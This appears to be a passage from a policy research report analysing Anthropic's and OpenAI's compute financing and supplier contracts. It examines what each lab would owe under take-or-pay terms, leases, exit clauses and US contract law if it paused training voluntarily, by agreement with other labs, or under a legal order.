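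Missing a milestone would cost Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI under the AMD warrant. Anthropic would be selling shares to Amazon, so without the deal it could sell them to someone else. If a pause forced it to accept a price 10 percent lower, raising $5 billion would take roughly $0.6 billion more in shares. That assumes other investors are willing to buy, which they might not be in a crash.

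### The vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic

The deal reported at about $36 billion closed at a slightly smaller size. Augment could find no public confirmation of it in early June 2026, but on June 9 Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion transaction with Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo called it the largest private financing ever "executed." The financing vehicle has $34.5 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI. Lenders are paying out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027.

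The vehicle borrows against Anthropic's promise to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years, and uses the money to buy them. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the systems. Any proceeds go to the senior investors first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

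If Anthropic defaulted while the whole debt was outstanding and the machines sold for $14 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the remaining $16 billion of the $30 billion owed to the senior investors. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the debt and Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of the owners' stake, from *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

| Who is exposed | Amount | Interest rate | Loss in the example |
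|---|---|---|---|
| First senior tranche (A1) | $6bn | 1 point above Treasury yields | None |
| Second senior tranche (A2) | $24bn | 5.75% | None |
| Junior tranche (B) | $4.5bn | 8.5% | $4.5bn |
| Owners of the vehicle | about $0.8bn | — | $0.8bn |
| Broadcom | Support of up to $29bn | — | $16bn |

Broadcom's risk depends on the price of used TPUs, which no filing gives. In April, Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on Anthropic's “continued commercial success.” Epoch AI finds the junior tranche more reassuring, because its investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. But they demanded an interest rate 2.75 points higher than the second senior tranche's. On $24 billion of debt, that gap would come to $660 million a year, though part of it exists because senior investors are repaid first.

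Google, which gains from TPU sales, supports the data centers much as another supplier supports the chips. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites where Fluidstack will house Anthropic's machines, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Broadcom has gone further by agreeing, under a separate lease, to accept $42 billion of notes instead of cash for rent. The notes accrue interest at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a breach. Compounded quarterly, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow over five years to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Paying in notes would help Anthropic save cash during a short pause, but the debt would become a heavy burden in a long one.

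Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, and later events mostly support that. Despite October's fall in neocloud shares, banks and Blackstone committed money on October 26 to a second, $63 billion vehicle for Anthropic's chips. They were willing to lend partly because Broadcom, a supplier, promised to absorb losses on the senior part of that debt too.

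### Lucent and Nortel

Telephone equipment makers financed their customers in the late 1990s. After the United States deregulated telecommunications in 1996, new phone and internet companies rushed to build networks, and many could not pay for the equipment. By 2000 the American manufacturer Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion.

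Lucent gave Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to office buildings, a credit line of up to $2 billion. A federal appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the sales. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent stopped lending. Lucent's annual revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion.

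Amazon and Google are far less exposed than Lucent was. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitments average about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue and 4.1 percent of Alphabet's. Amazon and Google also provided much of their support by buying shares, and a struggling lab does not have to repay that money. Broadcom is more like Lucent, because it guaranteed debt and agreed to accept notes as payment for rent, and a year of Anthropic's commitments equals about 39 percent of its revenue.

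Demand is also different. The telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone could use, and most of it was still dark after the crash, whereas AI labs spent much of 2026 short of chips. That shortage could become a surplus when the data centers now under construction open, and spare chips would lose their value faster than spare fiber did. Fiber can carry traffic for decades, so later internet companies benefited from the cheap capacity the telecom crash left behind.

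### What financial authorities have concluded

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have warned of a crash without predicting when one would come. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of that to come from outside the large technology companies' own cash flow, mostly through debt. A fall in AI share prices could then cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

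In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com years but thought a crash was less likely to spread through the financial system, because companies were not funding their AI investment mainly with debt. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI stocks, with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

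By then borrowing had become more important. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that private lenders' loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. These companies paid about the same interest rates as other borrowers, even though stock prices implied extraordinary growth. The paper argued that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits. The rating agency Moody's had warned in September 2025 that Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build for OpenAI, depended on a small number of AI companies to pay their bills.

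These assessments came before Broadcom's two vehicles and most of Anthropic's revenue growth. Lenders now have more to lose, but at least one of the labs is much better able to pay. The warnings therefore make a contraction plausible but don't show that it is close.

### How a forced contraction would differ from a pause

Developers have already made some safety decisions before any crash: OpenAI twice paused training in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model while lenders were still offering it money. The financing could fail before a longer pause becomes necessary, but there is no reason to expect it to fail when a pause is needed. Investors tend to withdraw when revenue disappoints or interest rates rise. The case for a pause would be strongest after a model proved more capable than its developers expected, and such a model would probably attract investment. A contraction would also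 end when investors returned, whether or not safety methods had improved.

A lab that chooses to pause keeps control of its chips, but if it defaults, its suppliers and creditors would probably sell or rent them to companies that still had money. When the telecom company Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in 2002, it listed about $22 billion of assets. A Singaporean company later bought a controlling stake for $250 million. If a failed lab's clusters sold at a similar discount, a richer rival could use them to train its next model. Total training might then fall by much less than the number of labs. The longer-lasting effect would be on future chip production, because suppliers with unpaid bills would build fewer data centers.

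Safety work would probably suffer more in a contraction than in a voluntary pause. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Musk's takeover left the company with heavy debt. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team the following March, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Those teams did different work from safety researchers at frontier labs, but neither group brought in revenue, which made both vulnerable in a budget crisis. A lab with cash could give its idle chips to safety researchers during a pause. Anthropic could also keep paying them through a long downturn, whereas a lab that needed new money every year would have to persuade investors to fund them.

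## What a buyer owes if it stops: payment terms, tranches and exit rights

A lab that pauses while it still has money keeps its chips but still owes payments on them. How much it could avoid paying depends on contract clauses about minimum payments, late delivery and termination. Anthropic had to describe the main clauses in its prospectus. OpenAI has made no such filing, and outsiders know little about how it could leave its contracts.

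Even Anthropic's public record is incomplete. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits filed with its prospectus lists a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. Its partners' filings add little. Cape Fear Advisors examined 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four in which both sides named each other. Alphabet, Google's parent, calls its customer “a private company”. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from Anthropic's summaries of its contracts.

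### The disclosed terms

Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and quoted several clauses in a report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). The Google clause reads, “If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference.” The Amazon clause is similar. The table combines these terms with those in later filings. It gives headline values for OpenAI because no minimum is public.

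| Contract | Minimum payment | Buyer's right to end it | Notice | Delivery conditions | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3bn, Apr 2026 – July 2033 | Only after a material breach that Google does not fix | Not disclosed | Payment follows delivery | Sean; Zinner |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0bn, May 2026 – Apr 2036 | Only after a material breach that Amazon does not fix | Not disclosed | Payment follows delivery | Sean; Zinner |
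| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9bn, Nov 2026 – mid-2033 | After a material breach that Microsoft does not fix; also for any undelivered tranche | Not disclosed | Payment follows delivery, tranche by tranche | Sean; Zinner |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Monthly fees until an exit takes effect; about $3.1bn a month at full capacity | Either side, after fixed periods ending Jan and Mar 2027 | 90 days, in writing | Fees rise as capacity arrives | Zinner; Cape Fear Advisors |
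| OpenAI and Oracle | Not disclosed (headline $300bn) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Not disclosed (headline $250bn) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | Not disclosed (headline $22.4bn) | Partly cancelable | Not disclosed | CoreWeave's usual terms start payment on a fixed date or on delivery | AIStockWire; CoreWeave's accounts |
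| OpenAI and Cerebras | Not disclosed (headline about $20bn) | Partly cancelable | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AIStockWire |

Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $34 billion a year, including $16.5 billion for Google. The published summaries omit how often Google and Amazon compare Anthropic's spending with the minimum, which matters a great deal for a short pause. Suppose a pause cut Anthropic's spending at Google to $8.5 billion for one year. If Google checks yearly, Anthropic would owe it the missing $8 billion at the end of that year. If Google checks only once, in 2033, Anthropic could make up the $8 billion through heavier use later and owe nothing extra. Anthropic mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the shortfall payments, which might include some right to carry spending forward, but the details are unpublished.

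AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, and the cloud minimums make up $276.2 billion of that. Most of the remaining $165.5 billion is probably equipment leases connected with Broadcom. Reuters put these leases at $161.2 billion, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. About 80 percent of the $518 billion in Reuters' draft was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which is close to AIStockWire's total. AIStockWire marks no other buyer's contracts as non-cancelable, mainly because Anthropic had to disclose so much.

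### Exits that depend on the supplier

The three cloud contracts let Anthropic leave over a supplier's breach only if the breach is material, meaning that it deprives Anthropic of much of what it was paying for. Months without a promised cluster might qualify, but an outage of a few hours would not. The supplier also gets a chance to fix the breach. Anthropic cannot use this exit just because it no longer wants the capacity, and if it left on a weak claim of breach, a court could find Anthropic itself in breach.

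Anthropic has somewhat more flexibility under the Microsoft contract because it can drop tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver. If Microsoft delivered three-quarters of the capacity but not the rest, Anthropic could drop the last quarter and would still owe the minimum on the other three. Late delivery is a realistic possibility, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. A lab that already wanted to slow down could use such a delay to drop the late tranche, although the public summaries do not show how late a tranche must be before the right applies.

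Some of Anthropic's leases have not started and may never start. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases due to begin between 2026 and 2028, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Some depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. If a town refuses the permit, the building never opens and Anthropic owes no rent on it. But a lab could not safely block a permit or financing to escape a lease, because American courts generally do not let a party benefit from the failure of a condition if it deliberately caused that failure.

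Anthropic keeps some flexibility by securing buildings early and putting off the larger spending on chips. Each building can take whichever chips are available when it opens. If Anthropic paused after securing a building but before ordering its chips, it would owe rent on the empty building but nothing for the chips.

Anthropic's commitments for buildings and power last much longer than those for chips. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year, take-or-pay terms and no cap on the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. If a contract started at $1 billion a year and rose by 3 percent annually, the 20 payments would total $26.9 billion. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center operator's power contract. In a long pause, Anthropic would find this building and power capacity the hardest to repurpose, because a gas plant built for one campus has few other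 customers.

### The SpaceX notice clause

Anthropic's firm obligation under its contract with SpaceX, disclosed in May 2026, was much smaller than the full value in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The fee was $1.25 billion a month, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* put the most that Anthropic could be held to at about $3.8 billion, or roughly three months of fees.

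SpaceX then had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission why it had not filed the contracts in full. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a letter in which SpaceX's lawyers wrote that either side could leave “without adverse contractual consequences”. They added that SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself. SpaceX had a reason to stress how easy leaving would be, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic. Even so, the letter is the clearest public statement that a lab could stop paying for a large block of compute without a penalty.

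The exit clause has become less generous as the contract has grown. The terms in SpaceX's June prospectus allowed notice to terminate only after the first three months. By October the monthly fee was rising to $3.1 billion, and the fixed periods ran to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. If Anthropic had decided at the start of December 2026 to leave both, it would still have owed about $12 billion to $19 billion, or 10 to 15 percent of the $120.5 billion ceiling, depending on how the fees divide between the two agreements.

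SpaceX has the same right to leave. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX would therefore lose a lot by ending the deal, but it could take the chips back in three months if it wanted them for its own models. A lab that relied on contracts like this one could pause cheaply, but it could also lose the compute that serves its customers.

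### What the record shows about OpenAI

Contracts with undisclosed cancellation terms make up 94 percent of the contract value that AIStockWire counts for OpenAI. The lack of disclosure does not show whether OpenAI is free to leave them.

Suppliers' accounts offer indirect evidence of how firmly buyers are bound. Under American accounting rules, a company may include future sales in its reported backlog only as far as the customer has a binding obligation, so the later years of a contract don't count if the customer could leave at short notice without a substantial penalty. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $281 billion. Oracle's backlog rose by $317 billion, to $455 billion, in the quarter when it signed its largest contract with OpenAI. Both companies must have concluded that OpenAI could not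 leave without a substantial penalty.

That conclusion is an inference, and the cost of exiting the contract is still unknown. A $30 billion termination fee would be substantial but far cheaper than paying Oracle $300 billion.

### What a court would make the buyer pay

The contracts' choice of law is unpublished, so general American contract law is the best available guide. Under that law, what a buyer owes if it stops depends heavily on whether the supplier claims a debt or damages.

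A lab with a take-or-pay contract for a year of capacity at $10 billion would owe the full $10 billion even if it used none of it. In *Universal Resources Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Co.* (1987), a federal appeals court reasoned that a gas buyer under such a contract had promised either to take the gas and pay for it or to pay without taking it. Paying without taking the gas was therefore a way of performing the contract, so the buyer could not challenge the payment as an excessive penalty for breach.

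If the lab has instead broken an ordinary promise to buy, it owes damages that cover only the supplier's loss. The supplier has a duty to mitigate, which means taking reasonable steps to reduce that loss. If the lab had promised to pay $10 billion and the supplier could rent the same chips to someone else for $7 billion, the damages would be $3 billion. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon look more like take-or-pay, because they require Anthropic to pay the shortfall and remain in force while it does.

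A lab that abandoned a contract might owe damages instead of the agreed payments. In the classic case, *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a North Carolina county ordered a bridge and then told the builder to stop, but the builder finished it and sent the bill. The court refused to make the county pay for work done after the builder knew the bridge was unwanted. By the same logic, if a lab announced in 2027 that it would never use clusters planned for 2029, the supplier could not build them anyway and charge the lab the full cost. Early notice would therefore make an exit cheaper. This is an inference, because the parties to a compute contract may have agreed on a fixed termination payment that overrides the usual rule.

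The supplier's duty to reduce its loss helps the lab less when chips are plentiful. In *Neri v. Retail Marine Corp.* (1972), a customer backed out of buying a boat, and the dealer sold it to someone else. New York's highest court still awarded the dealer its lost profit, because the dealer could have supplied both buyers. A cloud company with spare chips could likewise argue that it could have served both the lab and a new tenant. During a shortage this argument fails, because the company can serve the new tenant only by using the chips that the lab gave up.

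Equipment leases can be stricter still. A "hell or high water" clause makes the lessee pay rent even if the machines break down, so lenders can rely on the money. American commercial law automatically applies a similar rule to some business leases in which the owner only provides the financing. The vehicles that buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic seem to fit that description, and their lenders would probably have insisted on such a clause anyway, but nobody has published enough of the leases to confirm either point.

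### Events that excuse payment

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from performing. Courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could not find the liability insurance that its lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator, because the clause did not cover that problem and the operator could have foreseen it. Courts almost never accept falling demand or a shortage of money as force majeure.

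A change-of-law clause, common in long infrastructure contracts, may let the parties adjust the price, suspend the work or end the contract if a new law makes the deal illegal or much more expensive. According to Zinner's summary of Anthropic's three cloud contracts, they can be ended early only if the supplier breaches them, except for the undelivered Microsoft tranches. If that summary is complete, a new law would not let Anthropic terminate the contracts, but it might let Anthropic suspend payments or reduce the minimum under the unpublished exceptions.

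Bankruptcy is the most drastic way out. A company reorganizing under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code can reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can then claim damages as an unsecured creditor, but unsecured creditors often recover only part of what they are owed. For leases of land and buildings, the law also caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one to three years' worth, depending on how much of the lease remains. On a new 20-year lease at $1 billion a year, the landlord could claim $3 billion of the $20 billion. This cap does not apply to cloud contracts or chip leases.

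A financially healthy lab could not easily use bankruptcy to pay for a pause. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because the subsidiary was not in financial distress, and Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Some suppliers could also protect themselves better than ordinary creditors. For example, Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic, and at maturity it may recover them by keeping money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

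### A pause the lab chooses

If Anthropic chose to stop training, it would probably not breach any of its cloud contracts, because the published terms require it to pay but not to train. It would still owe the payments, even if it sincerely believed that the next model would be dangerous, because paying Google would not be dangerous and a force majeure clause would not cover a decision by Anthropic's own board.

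Anthropic would therefore keep paying the cloud minimums and the rent on its leased chips. Serving customers would count toward the minimums, so it would owe a shortfall only where its remaining use fell below them. It could give notice to SpaceX once the fixed periods ended, drop any Microsoft tranche that had not arrived, and hold off on chips for unfinished buildings. Leaving the SpaceX deal would save the most in the short run, up to $3.1 billion a month, but it would also return hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models. These points follow from published terms, which don't show whether Anthropic could sublet its other capacity without the suppliers' consent.

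Almost every conclusion about a voluntary pause by OpenAI is an inference. Its contract with CoreWeave is probably take-or-pay, since almost all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from such contracts. Oracle and Microsoft would presumably expect full payment, or a large fee, before releasing OpenAI from its commitments.

### A pause the labs agree on

An agreement among labs to pause would not change what each lab owes its suppliers. Courts would almost certainly treat a voluntary agreement as a choice, just like a pause by one lab, and a supplier that had not signed the agreement would keep all its rights.

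A court could award more in damages if several labs stopped at once. In the $10 billion example, a supplier that found a new tenant at $7 billion could claim $3 billion. If several labs stopped together and the best offer fell to $2 billion, the supplier could claim $8 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer would owe $10 billion in either case.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX train models as well as rent out compute, so some of them might sign the agreement too. Anthropic could then ask them to waive its minimum payments in the same document. Without a waiver, Anthropic would seem to have only a weak objection that Google had helped to idle the chips it was billing for, because the agreement would not prevent Anthropic from paying or from using the chips for inference. No published contract addresses this situation, so a lab would take a risk by joining before it negotiated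 with its suppliers.

### A pause that a government or court orders

A legal order gives a lab its best chance of relief, and the amount of relief would depend on what the order prohibits. Two 1944 California cases about wartime restrictions show the difference. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*, a restaurant had leased neon signs before the government banned outdoor lighting at night. The court released the restaurant from further payments because the ban had destroyed the purpose of the lease. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, a car dealer tried to leave a lease after the government restricted sales of new cars. The state's supreme court enforced the lease because the building still had valuable uses and the dealer could have foreseen the restrictions when it signed.

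A ban on training new models would be more like the car dealer's case. The lab could still use the chips to serve customers, so they would lose only some of their value to the lab. The lab would also have difficulty arguing that the risk was unforeseeable. Anthropic signed its current hosting contract with Google in March 2026 and was still amending it in October, months after it had publicly argued that the world should have the option to pause. A lab with no change-of-law clause would therefore probably have to keep paying, though this is an inference from old cases about much simpler leases. A well-drafted clause could reverse that outcome.

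The result would probably differ if the government ordered the data centers to shut down, because the supplier could not deliver. Under contracts that tie payment to delivery, the lab would normally owe nothing for the missing capacity. It could also cancel undelivered Microsoft tranches. Either the lab or its supplier could therefore bear the cost of the same halt in training, depending on which one the government restricted. A lab that leased the machines under a hell-or-high-water clause might have to pay in either case.

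A court order to stop may not excuse a lab under a force majeure clause, because these clauses usually exclude events that a party caused through its own fault. EconoTimes reports that California nonprofits have sued five groups of AI developers and asked the court to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems. If the nonprofits won by proving that a lab had acted unlawfully, its suppliers could argue that the lab had brought the order on itself. The lab's position would be even weaker if it settled the case by agreeing to stop.

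Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by dealing with the payments in the law that orders the pause. Minnesota did something similar in 1933, when it let homeowners postpone mortgage foreclosures during the Depression. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), even though the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. That prohibition does not apply to Congress, which could suspend minimum payments or extend contracts by the length of the pause. Suppliers and their lenders would then bear more of the cost, and they could sue the government for compensation.

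## How often large compute deals have been cut, delayed or renegotiated

Few disputes over compute contracts would reach a court, because companies that regret a contract usually try to negotiate an exit first. AI companies and their suppliers changed many deals in 2025 and 2026. Most of the cuts were to non-binding plans, and signed contracts generally grew.

### Nvidia's $100 billion letter

The best-known cut was to an investment that Nvidia, a supplier, had offered OpenAI. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2025). That December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no final agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also left the deal out of its $500 billion forecast of data-center orders, according to Tech Times.

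Nvidia's talks to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled by the end of January 2026 because some people at Nvidia had concerns about the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then told reporters that the investment was “never a commitment” (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). In February Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead. Neither company has disclosed paying the other for the change.

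The new deal gives OpenAI less money, but the $30 billion does not depend on installing anything, so it is safer in a pause. Under the earlier letter, OpenAI would have received an average of $10 billion for each gigawatt it installed. If it had stopped after three gigawatts, it would have lost access to as much as $70 billion. However, Tech Times reports that OpenAI also made binding commitments to use Nvidia's newest chips, so it is now more firmly tied to that hardware.

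### Data-center sites

OpenAI and its partners have dropped some Stargate sites and added larger ones. In March 2026, press reports said that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, after long financing talks and a change in OpenAI's needs. Meta then considered leasing the space. In October, SoftBank dropped a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, according to a market blog post, *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown’s giant data center dream* (Mark, 2026). OpenAI had named Lordstown as a Stargate site a year earlier.

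But OpenAI had already leased a much bigger site in the same state. In August it agreed to a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, for a campus on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant (Digital Journal, *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US*, 2026). *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the contracted capacity at 8,024 megawatts, which SB Energy would deliver in phases from 2028 to 2032. Press reports often use a figure of about 10 gigawatts, which is what the full campus would draw from the grid.

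Nvidia offered to guarantee the financing for this campus and then reduced the offer. The first proposal was for up to $250 billion and the revised one was for less than $120 billion, covering only the first half of the site, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that the risk had made Nvidia's investors very nervous. The guarantee Nvidia signed is capped at $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

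Most of that cut came from postponing a decision about the second half, since the amount per gigawatt fell only from $25 billion in the first proposal to about $21 billion in the signed guarantee. If nobody agrees to finance the second half, SB Energy may never build it, and OpenAI would presumably owe no rent on it. Kanchwala adds in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia will be the campus's only chip supplier and will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, so Nvidia still has much to gain from finishing the campus.

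SoftBank is the clearest case of a buyer paying to cancel. It lost $3.7 billion on canceled orders for gas turbines that would have supplied AI data centers with 13 gigawatts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. That is about $285 million per gigawatt, less than 1 percent of the $50 billion or more that a one-gigawatt data center costs. But turbines are only a small part of a data center, and SoftBank canceled before it had to pay for the accompanying buildings and chips.

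OpenAI may change its data center plans again. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a shift from building Stargate projects toward leasing cloud capacity. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed changing its capacity expectations for 2027 after several candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won in the November elections. Neither change would by itself release OpenAI from a signed contract.

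### Microsoft and Broadcom

OpenAI has twice negotiated more freedom over where it buys compute, but each time it promised to buy more from Microsoft in return. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead and OpenAI made a new commitment to Azure. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The October agreement also settled Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its rights to OpenAI's technology, so the $250 billion commitment was not solely in exchange for the freedom to use other suppliers.

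In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had also dropped plans for about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe. They attributed this largely to its decision not to supply additional compute for OpenAI's training. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity. OpenAI found other suppliers, so its training did not slow down.

OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom may have been delayed, but no cut has been confirmed. Two months after the companies announced their 10-gigawatt collaboration, Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts not to expect much revenue from it in 2026. The press later reported difficulty financing the chips. OpenAI and Broadcom have not published any minimum purchase, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay would cost OpenAI anything.

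### The record so far

The table lists these changes alongside the main contracts that grew. "Binding" means that the company giving something up had a legal duty or right before the change. Contract values come from the suppliers' and labs' disclosures and the trackers described earlier.

| Date | Original terms | Change | Who sought it | Known cost | Binding before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Microsoft is OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier | Right of first refusal only | OpenAI | New Azure commitment, size undisclosed | Yes |
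| Early 2025 | Microsoft plans and leases, about 2 GW | Dropped | Microsoft | Undisclosed | In part |
| Mar–Sept 2025 | OpenAI to pay CoreWeave $11.9bn | Raised to $22.4bn | OpenAI | — | Yes |
| Oct 2025 | Microsoft's right of first refusal | Removed | OpenAI | $250bn Azure commitment, in a wider deal | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI | $30bn share purchase | Nvidia | None disclosed | No |
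| Feb 2026 | OpenAI to pay Amazon $38bn | Raised to $138bn | Both | — | Yes |
| Mar 2026 | Larger Stargate campus in Abilene | Dropped | Oracle and OpenAI | Undisclosed | Apparently not |
| 2026 | OpenAI to pay Cerebras about $10bn | Raised to about $20bn | OpenAI | — | Yes |
| 2026 | SoftBank orders turbines for 13 GW | Canceled | SoftBank | $3.7bn | Apparently |
| Aug 2026 | Nvidia guarantee of up to $250bn in Ohio | Capped at $105bn, first half only | Nvidia | None disclosed | No |
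| Oct 2026 | Stargate site in Lordstown | Dropped | SoftBank | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| May–Oct 2026 | Anthropic to pay SpaceX up to $45bn | Raised to $120.5bn | Anthropic | — | Yes, with a 90-day exit |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic to pay Google at least $114.5bn | Raised to $121.3bn | Undisclosed | — | Yes |

No lab in the table reduced a signed commitment to buy compute. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave, Amazon and Cerebras and the ceiling of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX rose by a total of about $196 billion. Anthropic also signed new contracts after June 2026, including about $90 billion with Lambda, Nscale and Volta in August.

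Such reductions could still have happened without being reported, because companies announce new orders but have little reason to publicize a concession to a struggling customer. The contracts are also new. Most of OpenAI's payments to Oracle, for instance, are not yet due, so OpenAI has had little need so far to ask for relief. The record is therefore good evidence that announced plans change easily, but much weaker evidence that signed contracts do not.

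### OpenAI's compute plans

OpenAI's spending plans seem to have changed far more than its contracts. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, and in a presentation prepared in July it put the figure at about $856 billion. The two 2026 figures may count different things, because the later one includes infrastructure as well as compute (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

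| Date | Figure | Period | Average per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | about $1.4tn | 8 years | $175bn | Altman's total, including unsigned plans |
| Feb 2026 | about $600bn | To 2030 | $120bn over five years | Spending target |
| July 2026 | about $856bn | 2026–2030 | $171bn | Forecast prepared for a computing deal |

Much of the apparent cut in February could be because the new target covers a shorter period. Suppose OpenAI had planned to spend $1.4 trillion from 2026 to 2033, with spending growing by 30 percent a year. It would have spent 38 percent of that, about $531 billion, in the first five years, so the $600 billion target would have been a small increase. With flat spending, it would have spent $875 billion in the first five years, and the new target would have been a cut of almost a third. OpenAI has not published the yearly schedule behind the $1.4 trillion,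 so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer.

OpenAI's signed contracts grew even as its plan shrank. At the time of Altman's statement, OpenAI had signed for about $610 billion with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A year later its contracts came to $730.4 billion, after the additions from Amazon and Cerebras. More than half of the $1.4 trillion must have been outside those earlier contracts, so OpenAI could drop that part without asking a supplier for relief.

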